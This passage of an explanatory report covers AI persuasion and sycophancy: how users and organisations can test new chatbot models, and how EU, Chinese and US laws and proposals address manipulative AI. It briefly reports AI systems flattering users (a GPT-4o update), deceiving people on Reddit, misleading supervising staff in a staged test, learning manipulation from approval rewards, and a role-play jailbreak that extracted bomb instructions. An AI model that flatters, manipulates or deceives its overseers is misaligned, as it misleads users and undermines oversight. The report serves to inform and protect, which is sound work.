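- If one update in 20 has a serious new fault that adds 50 bad answers per 1,000, waiting avoids 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 on average.
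- If one update in five has such a fault, waiting avoids 50 ÷ 5 = 10.

Waiting does harm in the first case and good in the second. Nobody knows the real rate. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but one famous withdrawal is far too little evidence for an estimate.

The objection is strongest when the developer has published a specific improvement in the area a person needs. It is much weaker when the announcement is about faster coding or better slides, because the user then has no particular reason to expect better personal advice and loses little by using the old model for another week.

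### First weeks with a new model at home

Few of the precautions for a new model come from published advice to ordinary users. Some are adapted from advice to developers about their own testers, and the rest are inferred from the evidence.

| Precaution | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Wait a week or two before personal or weighty use | Inference from the GPT-4o update |
| Search the system card for manipulation and sycophancy | Inference from what developers do and don't test |
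| Start with tasks whose answers you can check | Inference |
| Describe a quarrel to it from both sides | Inference from how sycophancy works |
| Use text before voice | Published advice for developers' testers |
| Leave memory off at first | Published advice for developers' testers |

Most people can't realistically read a whole system card, since the one for GPT-6 Astra has more than 70 pages and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has more than 90. But searching for "manipulation", "persuasion" and "sycophancy" takes five minutes. Useful things to check are whether the tests involved real people and whether the new model did worse than the old one on anything. If a card has no result on persuasion, that isn't evidence that the model is either harmless or dangerous.

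The card also has to cover the specific model being considered. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Developers also sometimes correct a card after release, which is another small reason not to settle everything on the first day. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it.

Users can learn where a new model makes mistakes by giving it tasks they can check, such as totalling last month's bills or summarising a book they know well. But a model that does these tasks well may still flatter its users, as GPT-4o did despite its good results in maths and coding.

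A better test for flattery is to describe the same dispute from each side in separate chats. Suppose two neighbours disagree about who should pay for a broken fence. The user writes first as the neighbour who wants to split the bill, then in a new chat as the one who refuses to pay, keeping the facts the same. If the model tells each neighbour that they are clearly in the right, its support in a real dispute is no evidence that the user is right. If it gives the same verdict both times, that is mildly reassuring, though one dispute is a small sample and the model may recognise the test.

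Memory should be off for this, because otherwise the second chat could draw on the first. The case for leaving it off in general is weaker. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly, and the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues also gave little reason to turn it off.

The case for using text before voice is even weaker, so people who prefer to speak could use voice for practical questions from the first day and type only when asking about something personal.

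### Changing models at work

Unlike most individuals, an organisation can run the old and new models side by side. OpenAI did this in its user trial, and it could recover from its mistake because it still had the previous version. The following steps adapt these methods for a developer's customers, and they too are inferences. Under one published proposal, developers would start even earlier, at first letting only a few designated staff with no other access to the company's systems talk to a new model.

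A debt-advice charity might have 40 advisers who use a chatbot to draft letters and suggest repayment plans. When a new model comes out, the charity has four advisers try it for two weeks while the other 36 keep using the old one. It also gives both models 50 questions from past cases, with names removed. Real questions make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested. Some should involve clients who wanted to do something unwise, such as borrowing more to pay off a credit card, because a flattering model is most likely to fail on those.

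An experienced adviser then marks the answers without knowing which model wrote them, comparing each one with what the charity now knows to be right. Asking the four advisers which model they prefer would repeat OpenAI's mistake. Their unease is more useful than their approval, so if one of them feels that the new model agrees with clients too readily, the charity can extend the trial and look at more of those cases, even if the marks are good.

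How much 50 questions can reveal depends on how common the fault is. If it affects a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^50.

| Share of answers with the fault | Chance that it appears in 50 answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 39% |

A widespread fault like GPT-4o's would almost certainly show up in the new model's 50 answers, though the adviser would have to recognise it. To have a 90% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of answers, the charity would need about 230 questions. At five minutes an answer, marking 50 answers takes a little over four hours, and marking 230 would take about 19. The longer test makes sense for a large advice service but is probably too much for a charity of this size.

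The charity must also be able to return to the old version. Before the trial starts, it should ask its supplier how long that version will remain available, and name someone who can switch back without calling a meeting. Published advice for developers sets a target of under a minute for returning to the previous model. OpenAI took about a day, which a charity could accept if its letters can wait that long.

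Switching back to the old model doesn't correct the advice people have already received. If the charity records which model version it used for each case, it can find the clients it advised while using the faulty version and phone them before they take out another loan.

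## Laws and policy proposals

A law can protect people who have never thought about AI persuasion, whereas a charity that tests each new chatbot protects only its own clients. Several governments now have rules relevant to AI persuasion, and legislators and researchers have proposed more. Most of these measures deal with deception, addiction or severe harm. Few address long, fast answers full of factual claims, which the experiments suggest are the main way AI changes minds.

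### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into harmful decisions. On 4 February, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban, though the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that they are not binding.

A case must meet all four conditions listed in the guidelines. The guidelines also require a causal link, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition. Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells a cleaner who is behind with her rent that a loan offer expires at midnight. She borrows €2,000 and will have to repay €3,400.

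| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system | The lender uses the chatbot on its website |
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The deadline is false |
| The technique aims to distort the person's behaviour substantially, or has that effect | She had meant to ask her sister for the money first |
| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | She loses €1,400, more than a month's rent |
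| The technique plausibly caused the decision and the harm | She signed at 11.40 p.m., after asking twice whether the offer would still be there in the morning |

The lender has probably broken the ban, even if nobody told the chatbot to lie. The ban covers unintended effects unless they are incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The loan might also fall under a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation. One of the guidelines' examples is an algorithm that targets low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

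Small changes to the example would probably take it outside the first ban:

- The chatbot tells the same lie about a €15 phone case. Even if it fools a million customers and costs them €15 million in total, the harm to each one is slight.
- The chatbot gives 30 accurate facts in favour of the loan and invents no deadline. This looks like lawful persuasion, which the ban permits.
- The chatbot quotes too low an interest rate because the model made a mistake. The guidelines exempt such errors if the provider has warned users about them.

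Another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, can deal with the phone case. It requires only that a practice be likely to influence an average consumer's purchase, without proof that it did.

The ban protects people's money and health better than their political opinions. The guidelines recognise that subliminal techniques can shape opinions as well as decisions, but the harms they describe are financial, physical and psychological. A voter whose view of rent control moves by 10 points hasn't obviously suffered any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum says that automated profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm.

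A campaign could therefore probably stay within the law while telling a chatbot to give voters as many facts as possible, which was the most effective approach in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Such instructions can make a model less accurate, but the campaign might call the false claims honest errors and point to a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes. It's unclear whether this defence would work if the campaign knew that its instructions produced falsehoods.

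According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines are also lenient about personalised advertising, which they call "not inherently manipulative" provided that it doesn't exploit vulnerabilities or use the banned techniques. This leniency matters less than it seems, because personal data added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect in the largest study.

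### Tests before release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer than the ban to what the experiments measured. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The ban covers only distorted behaviour, and only where it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

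Signing the code is voluntary. Developers who sign it report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI signed the code, so it may have given regulators persuasion results even though its system cards contain none. Regulators might act on a worrying result, but users can't use an unpublished one to decide whether to ask a new model about an election.

In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes any test of persuasion. Thirty days is enough time to measure how much people's opinions change immediately after a conversation, but not to check a month later how much of the effect remains.

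A Senate bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill's text on Congress.wiki defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. This definition would cover a model that misled the staff supervising it, as Claude Opus 3 did in its staged test, but not one that won voters over with one-sided facts.

### Companion chatbots and time limits

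China has the most detailed rules on chatbots that offer emotional companionship. It released a draft at the end of 2025, which Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe as a response to addiction and other psychological harms. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article.

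Providers may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate their emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members. On other companion services, minors get a special mode with time limits, and those under 14 also need a guardian's consent. Parents can receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use, and block particular characters.

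The rule against flattery addresses a problem that warning banners failed to solve in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. It requires the provider to change the chatbot instead of relying on the user to resist it. But the measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless the service also offers continuing emotional interaction. They therefore cover a chatbot that tells someone every night that their family doesn't understand them, but not a question-answering service that gives slanted answers about pensions.

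China's fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health. The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's bans. But Chinese regulators can order a provider to stop offering the service, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

In the US, New York and California have passed narrower laws. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

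In China, a user who shows signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. These intervals are too long to fit the evidence on persuasion, because conversations in the contest with human experts lasted a median of 14 minutes. About eight such conversations would fit in two hours, and nearly 13 in three. A user who takes a break shortly before the two hours are up might also never see a reminder.

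Reminders could still help a heavy user notice that it's 3 a.m., although none of the trials of protections tested this. The procedures for suicidal users and the alerts to parents have a clearer purpose. A summary of her use might have alerted the parents of the 13-year-old girl in the London hospital to the thousands of messages before she fell ill.

China gives special protections mainly by age, to minors and elderly people. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a Chinese article on regulating these services, criticises this as too simple and argues that the rules should take users' mental state into account. The clinical evidence supports this, since the man whose chatbot endorsed his delusions was in his 30s. But to protect people with psychosis, a provider would have to identify them by asking users about their health or inferring it from their messages.

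A US Senate bill with 12 co-sponsors from both parties would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. To identify minors, companies would have to freeze every account until its owner had proved their age, for instance with an identity document or a face scan. A column in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this could link every chatbot conversation to a verified person. Adults would have to prove their age too, and some might then stop asking a chatbot about debts or illness.

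### Limits on length and speed

None of these laws limits the length or speed of a chatbot's replies, and Latham & Watkins list no such limit in China's measures. Yet such limits are among the few restrictions with direct experimental support. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by about 30%.

Limiting the length of all chatbots' replies would do too much damage, because a 55-word reply is useless to someone who wants a contract explained or a program written. A narrower rule could apply only to chatbots that a campaign or company has set up to persuade people. Their users would lose little except some of the persuasive material. The operator could get around the limit by prolonging the conversation, so the rule would also have to limit the total words in a conversation.

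### What disclosure can achieve

The AI Act also requires chatbot providers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, and it requires labels on deepfakes and some AI-written texts about matters of public interest. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that these duties apply in addition to the much narrower ban on deceptive techniques. The duties apply even when nobody is harmed.

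The label experiments suggest that these disclosure duties will do almost nothing to make AI less persuasive. They can still help people who would otherwise mistake an AI for a person. The volunteers in the week-long scam study might have treated the request to install an app differently if they had known which partner was an AI. The members of r/ChangeMyView could have disregarded the AI that posed as a rape victim. Fraudsters will ignore the duty, but authorities can then prosecute them for breaking it, which is easier to prove than manipulation.

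Better evidence supports a duty to disclose what the chatbot is trying to achieve. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, persuasion fell by about half. A law could require a political party to state at the top of the chat, "This chatbot will try to persuade you to oppose the new bypass, and its instructions are to hide that aim." Few parties would tell a chatbot to hide its aim if they had to publish that instruction.

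The wording of a disclosure would need testing before it became law, because "Sponsored" labels with a general warning failed to protect shoppers. An operator could also choose bland wording, such as "This assistant shares our perspective on transport." Disclosure is harder for ordinary assistants, because their developers may give them pages of instructions that few users would read. A disclosure duty therefore best suits chatbots with one clear persuasive purpose.

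### Independent tests, training incentives and liability

Some AI safety researchers want outsiders to evaluate how AI systems affect people's beliefs, developers to reveal more about how they train these systems, and the law to be clearer about who is liable when a chatbot causes harm. They hope to protect what they call cognitive security, people's ability to stay in control of their own beliefs and actions.

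The 2026 paper *Position* argues that developers should prioritise cognitive security and that research on it is too fragmented. The paper proposes methods of attack and defence to expose weaknesses and test countermeasures, as well as metrics for AI's effects on people's thinking. Shared metrics would make it possible to compare developers' results, which currently come from very different tests.

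Evaluators could use AI-simulated people to compare models quickly, and test with real people to check whether the simulations are right. This check is essential because simulated people have predicted real users' decisions poorly. But testing with real people is slow, and researchers can't ethically give volunteers a chatbot to see whether they become delusional.

Researchers could pay some users to stop using chatbots. Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid a random group of users to give up the site and compared their well-being with that of the others. A similar study of chatbots would provide the comparison group that most evidence on heavy use lacks. It would have to start soon, before chatbots become so useful that few people agree to give them up. It would not detect rare harms. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in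 10,000, a study of 2,000 people would probably not include any cases.

Developers could look for rare harms by releasing a model in stages. If a service released a new model to all of its 500 million users at once, a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual rollout as in clinical trials.

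| Release | Users | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with volunteers | 1,000 | 0.1 on average, so probably none |
| First stage, 1% of users | 5 million | 500 |
| Everyone at once | 500 million | 50,000 |

The first stage is large enough to reveal the fault and would spare most of the 50,000. But the developer has to find the 500, and counting complaints or thumbs-down ratings wouldn't be enough, because some people who pick up false beliefs from a chatbot rate the conversations highly. The developer would have to follow a sample of users over time and compare them with people who still had the old model.

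Openness about training could have helped with the faulty GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had announced that it was adding users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward signals, outsiders would have known to test for flattery on the first day. Although developers could object that such details are trade secrets, regulators wouldn't need the exact formula, and "this update gives more weight to user ratings" reveals little to a competitor.

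Liability works best where the harm is large and has a clear victim. A family with thousands of chat messages and a hospital record can at least argue that a chatbot contributed to an illness, although existing lawsuits show how hard causation is to prove. Persuasion that shifts millions of people slightly would be a matter for evaluators and regulators, because nobody will sue over, for example, a two-point change in their view of a tax.

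A developer could use a good test of persuasion to make a model more persuasive. This risk is real because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model much more persuasive by having a second model predict which replies would convince people. Supporters of such tests answer that a company with millions of users can already measure which replies persuade them in the short term, so a simulation helps outside evaluators more than it helps the company. That argument is weaker for fraudsters and small firms, who don't have millions of users to learn from. Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing a model's score but not the conversations or the software that predicts people's reactions.

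### Keeping research on human weaknesses out of training

Martin Skladany, a law professor, proposes in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* a legal ban on training AI models on behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would cover, for example, research on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain) and on how time pressure affects decisions. Skladany calls such limits on training data "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that restrict a model's output.

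Skladany argues that guardrails fail too often. One hacker got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game set in a fictional world where its safeguards didn't apply. Developers can't foresee every such trick, but they can search their training data before they train a model. To enforce the ban, governments could require documentation, inspect random samples of the data, and pay hackers who get forbidden knowledge out of a model. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical research and some educational tools.

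Casper and Mindermann recommend filtering weapons-related knowledge out of training data, and describe careful selection of that data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release. Knowledge of persuasion is harder to filter out than instructions for making a nerve agent, which appear in relatively few documents. Loss aversion, for example, is at work in every advertisement that reads "Don't miss out". Skladany concedes that a model might work out human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other, but argues that this is no reason to do nothing in the meantime.

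The experiments provide a stronger objection to removing psychology papers from training data. Models were most persuasive when they used facts, and Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate when trained on simulated users' approval. A developer could therefore remove every psychology paper and still teach a model to manipulate through its reward signals.

The ban could also weaken users' protection against manipulation. A chatbot that has never encountered research on false deadlines may be worse at warning a customer about one, and a warden has to recognise manipulation to be useful. Skladany's exceptions would cover only specialised tools, not the ordinary assistant that most people would ask.

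### The US bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, including by undermining the US government. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules, and individuals who broke its bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

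A chatbot that surpassed experts only at persuasion would not meet the first definition, because persuasion is one ability among many. It could meet the second if it were persuasive enough to bring down a government, but that effect would be far larger than any the experiments have measured.

The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Neither Roll Call nor the sponsors' summary mentions persuasion as such. The deception trait could cover almost any chatbot, since almost any chatbot can deceive someone if told to, as GPT-4o did on Reddit. It might also miss a model that changed millions of votes with accurate but one-sided facts.

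Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill's list of traits, read literally, would outlaw systems that people already use. The sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both traits are on the list. The bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that no other industry gets to regulate itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

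According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI is a priority for the new Congress. Such a bill might slow the arrival of more persuasive models, but it wouldn't restrict how anyone uses existing ones.

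### Free speech and vague rules

Rules about persuasion restrict speech, including speech that people want to hear. A government that can decide which arguments are manipulative could use that power against its critics. China's measures show how closely rules against manipulation can be tied to limits on political speech, because the article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that spreads rumours or violates "socialist core values".

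Regulators can avoid much of this danger by restricting conduct, regardless of the opinion a chatbot promotes. Inventing a deadline, posing as a doctor and hiding a paying sponsor are wrong whether the chatbot supports the left or the right. A legal limit on how far a chatbot can shift people's opinions, such as 5 points on a 100-point scale, would be much harder to defend. The shift depends on the audience and the strength of the case, so a chatbot might break the law just by making good arguments.

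It is also uncertain how far the US Constitution protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if that view prevailed, a ban on political chatbots would still affect the campaigns that use them and the voters who want to ask them questions.

Another problem is vagueness, as the Future of Privacy Forum finds some of the EU ban's conditions highly subjective. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss grief or fear, while a less scrupulous one might change nothing until it was taken to court. The usual reply is that courts already apply flexible standards such as reasonable care, and that examples in official guidelines make them clearer over time. A precise list of forbidden tricks would be easier to follow but also easier to evade,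 particularly for a model that can find new ones.

Even with clear definitions, a law would be hard to enforce. In the AI Watchdog trial, people rarely noticed manipulation, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most cases. It would have to test chatbots itself or examine samples of real conversations. Examining conversations is more informative, but it requires strict privacy rules because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an official.

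### The value of honest persuasion

A law that made every chatbot less persuasive would also prevent some good. AI conversations have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, corrected economic misconceptions and raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. A doctor's chatbot that persuades a patient to finish a course of antibiotics may use the same methods as one that sells a worthless supplement.

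The EU's exception for lawful persuasion protects these uses, but it also leaves the most effective method of persuasion legal for everyone. Legislators can't easily separate these uses from harmful ones by technique, because both can rely on a long list of claims. They could regulate accuracy instead, for example by requiring a campaign that sends a chatbot to a million voters to check a random sample of the chatbot's claims and publish the share that were false.

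Checking 400 of a chatbot's claims at five minutes each would take about 33 hours and estimate the share that are false to within about 5 percentage points. The check wouldn't catch selective use of true facts, and someone would have to settle disputes over what counts as false. But it would discourage instructions that make a model less accurate, and it wouldn't penalise a chatbot for being convincing.
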